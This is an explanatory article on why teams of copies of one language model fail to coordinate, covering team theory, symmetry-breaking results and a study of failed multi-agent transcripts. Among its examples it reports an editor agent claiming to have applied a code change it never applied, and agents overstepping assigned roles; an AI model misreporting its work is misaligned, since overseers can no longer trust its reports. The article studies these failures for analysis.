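# Coordination failures among copies of the same language model

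## The claim that copies of one model need no organization

Coordination failures among copies of the same language model occur when AI agents that all run one trained model fail to work together effectively. Developers assemble such agents into teams to write software, search the web or answer customers, although a single agent would often do the job better. The failures also bear on a forecast by several writers that companies staffed by AI copies will avoid most of the friction that slows human organizations, because the copies will want the same things and rarely misunderstand each other.

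### Agents, copies and contexts

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and a record of what it has seen so far, writes a message or a command, reads the result, and repeats. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, similarly defines agents as LLMs (large language models) "autonomously using tools in a loop", in an article that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The tools might be a web search or a program that runs code.

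An agent's context is all the text it can see at a given moment: instructions, messages and tool outputs. A copy is one running instance of a model, with its own context. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or share files to complete one task. The agents have shared weights when they all run the same trained model.

Copies of one model can fill different roles because they receive different instructions. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a support agent and an order-lookup agent both run Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a customer complains that an order isn't working, the lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which the support agent uses to diagnose the fault. The two agents have identical parameters, but only the lookup agent has read the order history.

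*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such teams, formally defines this arrangement. A mapping φ assigns each role v to a model, and under "full parameter sharing" φ(v) = m₁ for every role. The agents then differ only in their role prompts, their inputs and outputs, and their place in the workflow. In the notation of *Dr. MAS* (2026), another training method, the text that agent k produces at step t is a random draw, aₜ ∼ π_θₖ(· | sₜ), where θₖ is the agent's weights and sₜ is the conversation or other state it is given. Sharing weights makes θ the same for every agent, but the agents' states can still differ, and random sampling can produce different text even from the same state.

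Copies of one model share the same parameters, so they share what the model learned in training, such as facts, languages, coding habits, and a tendency to be cautious or to agree too readily. This may include teamwork, since a developer can train a model to work well with other instances of itself. Copies do not share a context, a role, or the outputs of tools that only one of them has called. They also have no common memory of earlier runs unless someone saves notes and adds them to each copy's context.

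Copies also diverge by chance. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, prompted several models 100 times each from a fixed position in a small signalling game. GPT-5.2 made the safe move in about 75% of cases and gambled in the rest, with the same weights and prompt each time. Because each agent's output becomes part of its context, a small early difference can grow.

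### Patel's automated firm

The clearest statement of the optimistic view is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. They review every code change and handle every negotiation, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". A human company has a principal-agent problem because its employees have aims of their own and it cannot fully check what they do. Patel's firm doesn't have this problem because every copy works only for the company's bottom line. He also writes that there will be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" between the copies.

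Patel was 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He was writing about AGIs, meaning descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a human can, and he said the essay was not a prediction about GPT-5.

Much of the argument depends on two assumptions about technology. The first is that a central "mega-Sundar" can repeatedly send out specialized copies and merge what they learn back into itself, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. The second is that models will send each other their internal numerical states instead of using language. Most current systems do neither. *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (2026) describes them as requiring each agent to write a natural-language message, which the system appends to another agent's context. That paper's own method, TFLOW, lets agents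 communicate in the space of weights, but it is a research prototype that needs a specially trained component for each receiving model. Patel's optimism about exchanging internal states does have a technical basis, because a receiver can interpret a state most easily when it has the same architecture and internal representations as the sender, as exact copies do. Even so, Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may want to keep discrete tokens, because having to compress a thought into a message is a useful discipline.

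Patel's firm also has an organization, with a center, specialists, and a large model that checks the predictions of smaller ones. The specialists are "distilled" copies, which are trained to reproduce part of a larger model's ability, so they do not have identical weights. Patel asks how the firm would turn its data into plans, whether through an all-powerful board or through departments that compete for computing power, and he treats such choices as part of what people today call "culture".

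The comparison with corporate culture holds up to a point. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, write that culture lets the members of a firm coordinate without reaching explicit agreement every time. Gorton and Zentefis (2021), in *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm*, argue that firms exist because shared assumptions sometimes fill gaps that no detailed contract could. A model's trained habits serve partly the same purpose, since nobody has to explain to each copy what tidy code looks like. But for Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, a culture belongs to a group that has solved problems together for long enough to teach its solutions to newcomers, and freshly started copies have no such history. The economist Jacques Crémer, whose definition Weber and Camerer largely adopt, defines culture as the knowledge that a firm's employees share and the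 general population does not. By that standard, a model's weights are closer to common schooling than to company culture, because copies in every other company have them too. Culture also leaves room for misunderstanding. In Gorton and Zentefis's model, employees who hear the same instruction from the chief executive interpret it differently, according to their personal experience.

### Copies have no conflicting goals

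The optimistic picture combines three claims, and the narrowest concerns motives. Wei Dai made it several years before Patel, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai argued that a company whose workers are all AGIs aligned with its chief executive would avoid almost all the coordination costs "that are caused by value differences", such as monitoring, costly signaling and the principal-agent problem. In the discussion under the post, Dai explained that copies with the same values can simply ask each other for information and expect an honest answer. The economists Hadfield and Koh raise a similar idea in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), noting that the obstacles to unlimited growth of firms seem intrinsic to humans, and that designers could in principle build agents with no urge to shirk.

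Hadfield and Koh also give reasons to doubt the claim. Designers cannot be sure what a trained model is optimizing, and recent work has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences. If a model's preferences shift with what it has just read, two copies with different contexts may prefer different outcomes. A user can also create a conflict on purpose by telling one copy to sell a car and another to buy it.

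Transcripts would count against this claim if they showed copies with a common task withholding facts for advantage or protecting their own part of the work at the team's expense. The absence of such behavior in settings that reward it would support the claim. A team's failure would not count against it if every member was trying to finish the job.

The early debate ended up at that last case. Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, pointed out that information would still sit in different places and take effort to move. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he disagreed with it. Dai thought these problems were much smaller than those caused by clashing values, and Shah came to agree. Dai remained somewhat unsure because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent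 with quite poor coordination". Present-day systems give a sense of the overhead Shah described. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent versions typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicate context, exchange messages and summarize results at each handoff.

Weber and Camerer produced an example of Hanson's point in a laboratory experiment with people. They paid pairs of students to work through a set of sixteen office pictures, with one student describing eight of them and the other picking them out in the right order. Both earned more the faster they finished. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth, because the pairs had shortened their descriptions to private labels. One pair said "PowerPoint" for a picture that another pair called "Guy hunching". The experimenters then merged pairs, so that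 one student described pictures to a familiar partner and a newcomer at once, and the average time rose to 130 seconds. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener does not explain the slowdown. The students had the same pictures and a common interest in speed, but the newcomer did not know the other pair's shorthand.

### Copies can predict one another

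A stronger claim is that a copy can work out what its partner will do by asking what it would do itself. Formal results on identical agents give conditions under which this reasoning works, and it can also be tested directly. The test uses a convention, an arbitrary choice that succeeds only if both agents make it the same way, and the agents cannot communicate beforehand. Evidence that two agents running the same model match more often than two running different models would support the claim. It would be weakened if they match no more often, or if learning that the partner is a copy makes no difference.

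Cat & Dog, the signalling game that Hayler and colleagues used, is such a test. Alice sees an animal and Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on or off at no loss, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains half a point if he declines to guess. Either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" would work perfectly, but without a prior agreement the sound choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

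Gemini 3 Pro always adopted "light on means cat", so it coordinated well with itself and badly with other models. This supports the claim, but only for one model in one game. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, and if cats and dogs are equally likely, a blind guess has an average payoff of zero. The models behaved as if they and their copies shared an idea of the natural signal, but they mostly did not.

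### Copies act coherently without coordination structure

The broadest claim is that a group of copies will behave as one organization without any coordination structure. Coordination structure is anything outside the weights that arranges the work, such as roles, message rules, task ownership, locks on shared files, a lead agent, or checks. Some people who expect large groups of AIs also expect them to need it. *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay on groups of AGIs whose members may start out identical, assumes that they "will need structures and norms" for collaborating, and that those norms do some of the work of solving a problem.

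The natural test of this claim is to compare a team of copies with the solo baseline, the score of one agent that has the whole task and all the information. If an unstructured team matches the baseline, and adding roles or rules brings no further gain, the claim holds for that kind of task. If the team falls short, and changing its structure but not the model's weights closes the gap, the claim fails for that kind of task, and a taxonomy of failure modes can help identify where the run went wrong. Agreement among the copies is weak evidence by itself. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent are likely to make correlated mistakes, so they may all agree on a wrong answer.

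Agents sometimes coordinate without being asked to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a study from Tampere University, four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a storage space that the prompt described as the agent's own. All four actually shared the same space, and two of them held complementary halves of one computation. No prompt mentioned other agents. Whether a model coordinated depended on whether it wrote down its intermediate result and later looked at the store again. Models took that second look when the prompt included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" and didn't when it was left out. The agents had no roles or protocol, but their coordination still depended on a shared store and a line of instruction, both of which lie outside the model's weights.

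### Whether shared weights are enough, and whether they help

If a same-model team fails at a task that the model can do alone, shared weights are not sufficient for coordination on that task. They might still help, since a mixed team might have done worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses a design that can test both whether shared weights are sufficient and whether they help. In the solo condition, one agent gets the whole problem, answers it, and has one chance to revise, which roughly matches the extra passes that a partner's messages would provide. In the second condition, two copies with independent contexts each get half the information. The third condition is the same but uses two different models. Every combination runs 50 times, with scores from 0 to 1. The coordination loss, which the paper calls the collaboration tax, is the solo score minus the team score.

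Swapping in a different model also changes the team's ability, so scores from mixed pairs need careful interpretation. If model A is stronger than model B, a mixed pair that scores between two As and two Bs may do so only because B is weaker. Being identical probably helps if the mixed pair scores below both same-model pairs, and probably hurts if it scores above both.

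## What theory says about identical agents

Long before language models existed, economists and computer scientists worked out what cooperative agents, and identical agents, can achieve together.

### One goal, different information

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak proposed to analyze organizations mathematically, starting with a simple kind that he called a team. He and Roy Radner developed the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team have the same interests and beliefs, but they see different things and control different decisions. Nobody shirks, lies or bargains, so a team is a good model of copies that have no conflicting goals.

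*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) gives the general form of the problem. Some facts x about the world are uncertain, but everyone knows how likely each possibility is. Each agent i will learn yᵢ, which is partial information about x, and then act. Before anyone learns anything, a planner chooses a rule δᵢ for each agent so that the rules together maximize the expected payoff E[u(x, δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ))]. Each agent's decision can depend only on what that agent knows, a condition Arrow calls informational feasibility.

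A small example shows how much this condition can lower a team's accuracy. Two copies of a model each see one fair random bit, and copy 1 must report for the team whether the two bits differ. Whatever copy 1 sees, copy 2's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any rule copy 1 follows is right half the time. If copy 2 first sends its bit, copy 1 can compare the two and always be right. An agent that saw both bits would also always be right, so the coordination loss is 1/2 without a message and zero with one.

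Being identical doesn't help the silent team. Copy 1 may be able to work out exactly what copy 2 would do after seeing a 0 or a 1, but it still doesn't know which one copy 2 saw.

Arrow's own example concerns managers who each control one resource. A unit of the joint product takes one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. If the managers knew all the supplies, each would commit an amount equal to the smallest one, and nothing would be wasted. When they know only their own supplies, the best rule is to commit everything up to a fixed ceiling. Suppose there are two resources, each supply is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit used elsewhere earns a quarter of what a unit of the joint product earns. Arrow's condition for the ceiling y then becomes (1 − y)² = ½(1 − y). The left side is the chance that both supplies exceed y,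 so that a higher ceiling yields more product. The right side is the expected earnings lost by taking the extra resources away from their other use. The best ceiling is therefore one half. The team earns 17/48 on average, 15% less than the 20/48 it would earn under full information, even though both managers follow the same rule and no other pair of rules does better.

Such losses can be hard to avoid even though language-model agents can send each other long messages, because one copy may not know which of its facts the other needs. One bit was enough in the first example because both copies knew which fact mattered. Now suppose that copy 2 holds 1,024 random bits and only copy 1 knows which of them it must compare with its own. Either copy 2 sends all 1,024, or copy 1 asks for the one it needs, which takes a 10-bit question and a 1-bit answer.

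*The Collaboration Tax* takes its definition of coordination loss from Marschak's framework and proves that the loss can't be negative when the single agent acts optimally. That agent has all the information, so it could always do whatever the team would have done. Real models don't act optimally, so a team can occasionally beat the single agent, and the paper reports a few such cases.

### The difficulty of finding a joint plan

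Team theory describes the best rules, but there is no guarantee that anyone can find them. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) analyzes how hard the search is when agents act over many steps. It uses a model called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions together determine a common reward and the probabilities of what happens next. An agent's policy maps everything it has observed so far to an action. The problem is to decide whether any combination of policies achieves an average total reward of at least a given amount within a fixed number of steps.

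If a single agent sees the full state of the world, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and any algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

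The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a huge grid, where only certain tiles may sit next to each other. The environment shows each of two agents a randomly chosen square, occasionally the same one, and each agent names a tile for its square. If the squares are the same, the agents must name the same tile, and if the squares are neighbors, the tiles must fit. The agents can guarantee a perfect score only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Two copies with the same deterministic tiling rule automatically name the same tile for the same square, but the hard part is finding a valid tiling, so restricting the search to identical agents makes this problem no easier.

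The result also holds when the agents' combined observations would reveal the complete state, so dividing the information among them is enough to make planning hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for three or more agents, and the journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* covers the two-agent case.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so a developer can't use them to predict whether a particular software project will be hard to divide. Agents that could share every observation instantly and without penalty would face only the single-agent problem. Some team problems also have simple solutions. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's proof that linear rules are optimal when the uncertain quantities follow a normal distribution and the loss is quadratic. The general team problem is NP-hard even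 when each agent acts only once, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

### Identical agents that need to act differently

Copies that know the same facts can still fail to coordinate because they are too similar. Suppose two copies receive the same prompt and must take different tasks, A and B, choosing at the same time without communicating. If they reason deterministically, they always pick the same task. More intelligence doesn't help, because both copies still follow the same reasoning to the same choice. If copy 1 predicts that its partner will choose A and switches to B, copy 2 makes the same prediction and also switches.

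The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved a general version of this in 1980 for networks of identical processors that have to choose a leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, explain her argument with four processors in a ring, where opposite processors are always in the same state. If one processor becomes the leader, the opposite one does too, so the ring either ends up with two leaders or never finishes choosing.

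*Leader Election*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives a short proof that processors working in synchronized rounds stay in identical states if they start that way. In each round they send the same messages, receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they finish in the same state. The argument applies to fully connected networks as well as rings. Two copies that talk directly to each other will therefore stay identical however long they talk, if they always speak simultaneously and say the same thing.

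The synchronized timing matters. Kranakis (1996), in *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks*, notes that in Angluin's own model a fully connected network can establish a center deterministically, while four processors in a cycle can't. When agents take turns, the order of speaking can break the tie, because only the second agent has read a message before it first speaks.

Computer scientists often illustrate the problem with philosophers at a round table. One chopstick lies between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides to eat. If everyone picks up the left one and holds on to it, nobody can eat, which is called deadlock. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that identical, deterministic philosophers can't be sure of avoiding deadlock if they start in identical states and have no central process or memory.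 In each round of the proof, the philosophers take one small action each, in order around the table. If their situations are symmetric at the start of a round, they are symmetric again at the end.

In Lehmann and Rabin's remedy, a hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose the left or right chopstick, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats; otherwise the philosopher puts the first one down and flips again. The probability of deadlock is zero, even if an adversary who knows all the past coin flips decides who acts next. One philosopher may still go hungry forever while others eat. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that the method fails for some other arrangements of philosophers and chopsticks, and proposed random priorities instead.

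Randomizing also helps the two copies that must divide tasks A and B. If each independently picks A with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. If the copies can detect a collision and try again, they need two attempts on average, and the chance of ten straight failures is less than one in a thousand. Retrying is safe only when a collision does no lasting harm. If both copies issue the same refund, for example, the customer has already been paid twice by the time they detect the collision.

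Larger groups don't necessarily need many more attempts. In Itai and Rodeh's method for a ring, if a processors are still in contention, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only those go on to the next round, and if there are none, all a processors try again. The average number of rounds approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. The processors do need a rough count of the ring's size, because randomization can't reliably elect a leader in a ring of unknown size.

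Giving the copies different labels is simpler. If the instructions call one copy "agent 1" and the other "agent 2", and both know that agent 1 takes task A, they succeed on the first try. Lehmann and Rabin had to rule out this shortcut by requiring every philosopher and every shared variable to start in the same state. Otherwise, they point out, a designer could code a different protocol for each philosopher in the starting values. A developer does the same thing by giving copies different role prompts.

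Identical agents have an advantage when the task is to make the same choice. If two copies independently choose between A and B, each picking A with probability p, they match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is never below 1/2. Suppose one model picks A 90% of the time and another picks it 10% of the time. Two copies of either model match in 82% of cases, while a mixed pair matches in 18%. A same-model pair can therefore look well coordinated on a task that requires matching and badly coordinated on one that requires different choices, even if its choice probabilities are the same in both.

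### Conventions fixed in advance

The best theoretical argument that shared weights help copies coordinate builds on team theory, in which a planner chooses all the agents' rules together before they separate. A model's weights could store such a joint plan, so each copy would already know what the others will do in a given situation and what their messages mean.

Two economic accounts of corporate culture describe similar benefits among people. The economist David Kreps describes culture as principles that guide employees and managers when something unforeseen happens. The principles supply focal points, which are options that everyone sees as the obvious choice. A principle can cover cases that nobody listed, which would be just as useful to copies facing an unfamiliar task. Kreps concluded that economists still lacked the tools to complete this account, especially a framework for dealing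 with the unforeseen.

*Corporate Culture* (Crémer, 1993) attributes the benefit to shared knowledge, which can replace some communication. In the bit-comparison example, copy 2 could send a single bit because both copies already understood that "1" meant "I saw a 1". Without a shared code, copy 2 would also have had to explain its message.

But sharing parameters doesn't guarantee that two copies share a code, because a single network can encode messages one way when sending and decode them another way when receiving. Suppose a model sends the bit it saw, but reads a received 1 as 0 and a received 0 as 1. Two copies of this model would give the wrong answer every time in the bit-comparison task.

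Training can fix this if it rewards the joint result. The sender and receiver can each use either of two codes, and they always score 1 if their codes match and 0 if they don't. Training copies together on the team's score would therefore favor matching codes, although which code they settle on is arbitrary. A separately trained model might settle on the opposite code, and the two models would then fail together even though each works perfectly with its own copies.

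Training on human text teaches a model many conventions that people follow, such as writing "1" to mean 1. This training doesn't directly test whether two copies would make matching choices where people have no convention. In the cat-and-dog signalling game, Gemini 3 Pro had a consistent code and GPT-5.2 did not, although copies of each model had identical weights.

A convention for dividing tasks also requires some difference between the agents. The rule "the lower-numbered agent takes task A" would solve the task-division problem, but copies can follow it only if they have been given different numbers.

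### How language models differ from the theory

Most language-model agents don't meet the conditions of the impossibility proofs, because they usually sample their text at random and rarely have identical inputs for long. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave language models the dining philosophers problem and found that changes to the prompt and the message rules could eliminate deadlock for a model that otherwise deadlocked in most runs.

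Random sampling, however, helps less than a fair coin flip when the model strongly prefers one option. If a model picks task A 95% of the time, two copies split the tasks in only 9.5% of attempts and need more than ten attempts on average, so despite the randomness they behave almost like the deterministic agents in the proofs.

The copies' choices may also be correlated. If ρ is the correlation between them, the chance of choosing different tasks becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Suppose that half of all prompts lead the model to pick A 95% of the time, and the other half lead it to pick B 95% of the time. Over many prompts, the model picks each task equally often. But the two copies see the same prompt each time, so they choose different tasks only 9.5% of the time, compared with 50% if each chose independently by flipping a fair coin.

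Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, argue that it is safe enough for agents sharing a limited resource to use the same random rule, as long as their draws are independent. The risk comes from agents that apply similar reasoning to the same history, because they tend to make their requests at the same time. Suppose there is room for one agent, and three agents each request the resource with probability 1/3. If their choices are independent, more than one request arrives in 25.9% of rounds. If their choices are perfectly correlated, each agent still requests the resource a third of the time, but no round has exactly one request.

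Team theory also assumes that agents know the probabilities and the payoff, and that they follow rules a planner has already chosen. Copies of a language model often receive a task nobody has planned for and have to decide who does what as they work. Their messages take time and context space, and a partner may misread them. A team of copies can therefore do worse than the theoretical optimum for its information if its members leave out a fact they could have sent or don't ask for one they needed.

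## What transcripts of failed runs show

Theory can show which coordination failures are possible among copies of a model, but not how often each one happens. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies that question using 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems. It labels the failures with a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The paper lists a single language model for each configuration.

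Two of the seven systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. In HyperAgent, a planner directs a navigator that finds code, an editor that changes it and an executor that runs it. The AppWorld team has a supervisor and one agent for each everyday app, such as Gmail or Spotify. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose teams. AG2 is a toolkit for building agents, and the study used it for mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed, so these rates don't show which system is best.

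### How the annotators built the list

Six experts first read 150 transcripts from five of the systems. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They used open coding, a social science method in which readers describe what they see in their own words before settling on categories. They compared their descriptions across systems, grouped them, and stopped when more reading turned up nothing new.

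In each of three rounds, three annotators then independently labelled the same five transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. The working list shrank from 18 failure modes to 14 over the three rounds.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. It is defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of labels on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three rounds gave 0.24, 0.92 and 0.84, and the 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues report is the average of the last two. The low first score means that even experts agreed on little until they had argued over the definitions, so someone who uses the list without that preparation may well apply it differently.

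Reading all 1,642 transcripts by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label them using the definitions and some labelled examples. On transcripts it had not seen, this judge agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Chance agreement was therefore about 74%, since (0.94 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77. It was that high because most failure modes are absent from most transcripts, so two labellers who usually write "absent" will usually agree. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of the failures that it flagged. Human annotators who applied the finished list to two systems not used to develop it reached a kappa of 0.79.

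### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out, and an agent goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
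| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
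| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that matters to another agent | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the objective | 6.2% |
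| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but do it badly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures the judge marked, not the proportion of transcripts in which each mode appears. One transcript can contain several modes.

An April 2025 preprint, based on only about 200 transcripts, gave different shares, which many later articles may still repeat. It attributed 0.5% of failures to role disobedience and 1.66% to information withholding, compared with 17% to step repetition and 14% to reasoning-action mismatch. The shares are of the same order of magnitude in both versions. The two failures that sound most like poor teamwork are rare, and the most common ones are failures that a single agent could make on its own.

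A common failure isn't necessarily harmful. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and found step repetition in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 20% of its failed ones. Withholding information appeared only in failed runs, and they concluded that it is highly likely to derail a task. There is very little evidence for that conclusion. The rates were 5% of failed runs for ChatDev and 5.6% for MetaGPT, which are consistent with one run out of 20 and one out of 18, so a single run in each system probably accounts for the whole difference.

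### Disobeying a role

Role disobedience occurs when an agent doesn't keep to the responsibilities and limits of its role, and it may lead the agent to behave like another agent. In ChatDev, where agents talk in pairs, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints of the task. It did this by writing the marker that closes the conversation.

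ChatDev's design allowed either agent to write that marker. The chief executive's original prompt described an "active decision-maker" but didn't reserve the right to end a discussion for that role. In the GPT-4o runs, both agents had learned from the same training what chief executives and product officers usually do, possibly including that the boss has the last word. Even if they had learned this, the team still needed a rule about who could close the conversation. A set of prompt changes that included such a rule raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model.

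Copies of the same model also lack the differences in skill that help keep people in their roles. When a HyperAgent team was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, the navigator only had to find the relevant code, but it also worked out a possible fix. All the roles ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the navigator could program as well as the editor, and only its instructions made it a navigator.

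How well a model follows such instructions depends on its weights. In ChatDev, the judge marked role disobedience in 45 of 100 transcripts when the agents ran CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and in 4 of 100 when they ran Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). The agents in each team had identical weights, so the difference came from which weights they shared. The CodeLlama runs may also explain part of the increase in role disobedience between the preprint and the final count.

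### Withholding information

Information withholding includes any failure to share important data or insights that could affect another agent's decisions, whether or not the agent meant to hide them.

The main example comes from AppWorld, with GPT-4o in every role. The supervisor had the user's login details and the phone agent had the documentation for the phone app, so they had to combine what they knew to log in. The phone agent read what format the username should have but never told the supervisor, and the supervisor never asked. Each failed login gave them another chance to correct the omission, but they kept retrying without doing so and never completed the task.

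Shared weights couldn't have given the supervisor this information, because only the phone agent had read the documentation containing it. But they might have helped the phone agent realize that the supervisor needed it. In principle, the phone agent could have imagined having the login details without the documentation and asked what it would want to know. It still left the format out, even though the supervisor was a copy of the same model, which should have made its needs easier to predict. Cemri and colleagues interpret such failures as a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and need. They add that standard message formats won't be enough to prevent them, because these agents already shared a framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language.

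Another AppWorld team had to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, a temporary code that lets a program use an account. The supervisor looked up the user's passwords instead, and the team used the password as the token. The request got through this time, but the supervisor misapplied it. Cemri and colleagues classify the case as a failure to ask for clarification. Both agents were copies of GPT-4o, which had almost certainly learned the difference between a password and a token, but the supervisor didn't use that knowledge when it read the request.

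The judge marked withholding of information only twice in 400 ChatDev and MetaGPT transcripts with CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder, though other failures were common. Withholding is also easy to miss, because a judge has to notice that one agent knew something, that another needed it, and that no message between them mentioned it.

### Drifting from the task

In task derailment, agents move away from the objective and do something irrelevant or unproductive. In one AG2 transcript, the task was to find how much John spent on goats and cows at a market. The assistant correctly worked out $4,500, but then calculated how much of his $10,000 he had left and gave $5,500 as the final answer.

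This example has only one language model, so shared weights are irrelevant to it. The assistant's partner, mathproxyagent, is a program that runs the assistant's code and returns the output, sometimes with a stock prompt to continue. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 423 of the transcripts that the judge had marked with at least one inter-agent failure. They set aside the 258 that came from AG2 runs of this kind because a program that only executes code has no beliefs or knowledge for the model to misjudge.

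Agents in real teams do drift from their task, but the cause can lie outside the agents. Ishfaq and Melo describe a ChatDev run in which the task called for a command-line program but the programmer agent drifted towards a graphical one. The framework had added a setting for graphical design, so even copies that understood each other perfectly would have had conflicting instructions.

Stronger models derail less often. The judge marked derailment in 76 of 100 ChatDev transcripts with CodeLlama and 9 of 100 with Qwen2.5-Coder. In MetaGPT, the counts were 57 and 0.

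### Stopping too early

Premature termination means ending a conversation or task before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objective. In one example, a HyperAgent team had to change a method in Flask, a web framework. The editor wrote a new version but ended its subtask without applying the change, and reported that it had applied it. The executor then took over and discovered the error when a test failed because the method didn't accept the new parameter.

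A copy's weights contain no information about whether a file has changed. The executor found out by running a test, which any competent agent could have done, whatever model it ran. Shared weights did not make the editor's report reliable either. In the Matplotlib run described above, the executor told the planner that its output was "just an example", and the planner still thanked it for running the test.

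The counts for Qwen2.5-Coder show how much stopping depends on the surrounding system. ChatDev and MetaGPT each attempted the same 100 programming tasks with this model. The judge marked premature termination in 1 ChatDev transcript and 47 MetaGPT transcripts. It marked the opposite failure, not recognizing when to stop, in 94 ChatDev transcripts and 3 MetaGPT transcripts. Both systems used the same weights, so the weights can't explain the difference. AppWorld also tends to end early, which Cemri and colleagues tentatively attribute to its lack of a predefined workflow.

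### One symptom, several causes

When an agent acts as if it lacks some piece of information, a reader needs the transcript to tell whether the agent never received it or received it and didn't use it. The phone agent's supervisor never received the username format. In a different system, agents reviewed each other's work on a problem about how long a painter needs for the remaining 7 of 12 rooms, at 7 hours each. One agent correctly answered 49 hours, and the other answered 14. The second agent reviewed the first agent's solution, accepted that the painter needed 49 more hours, and then gave 14 as its final answer again.

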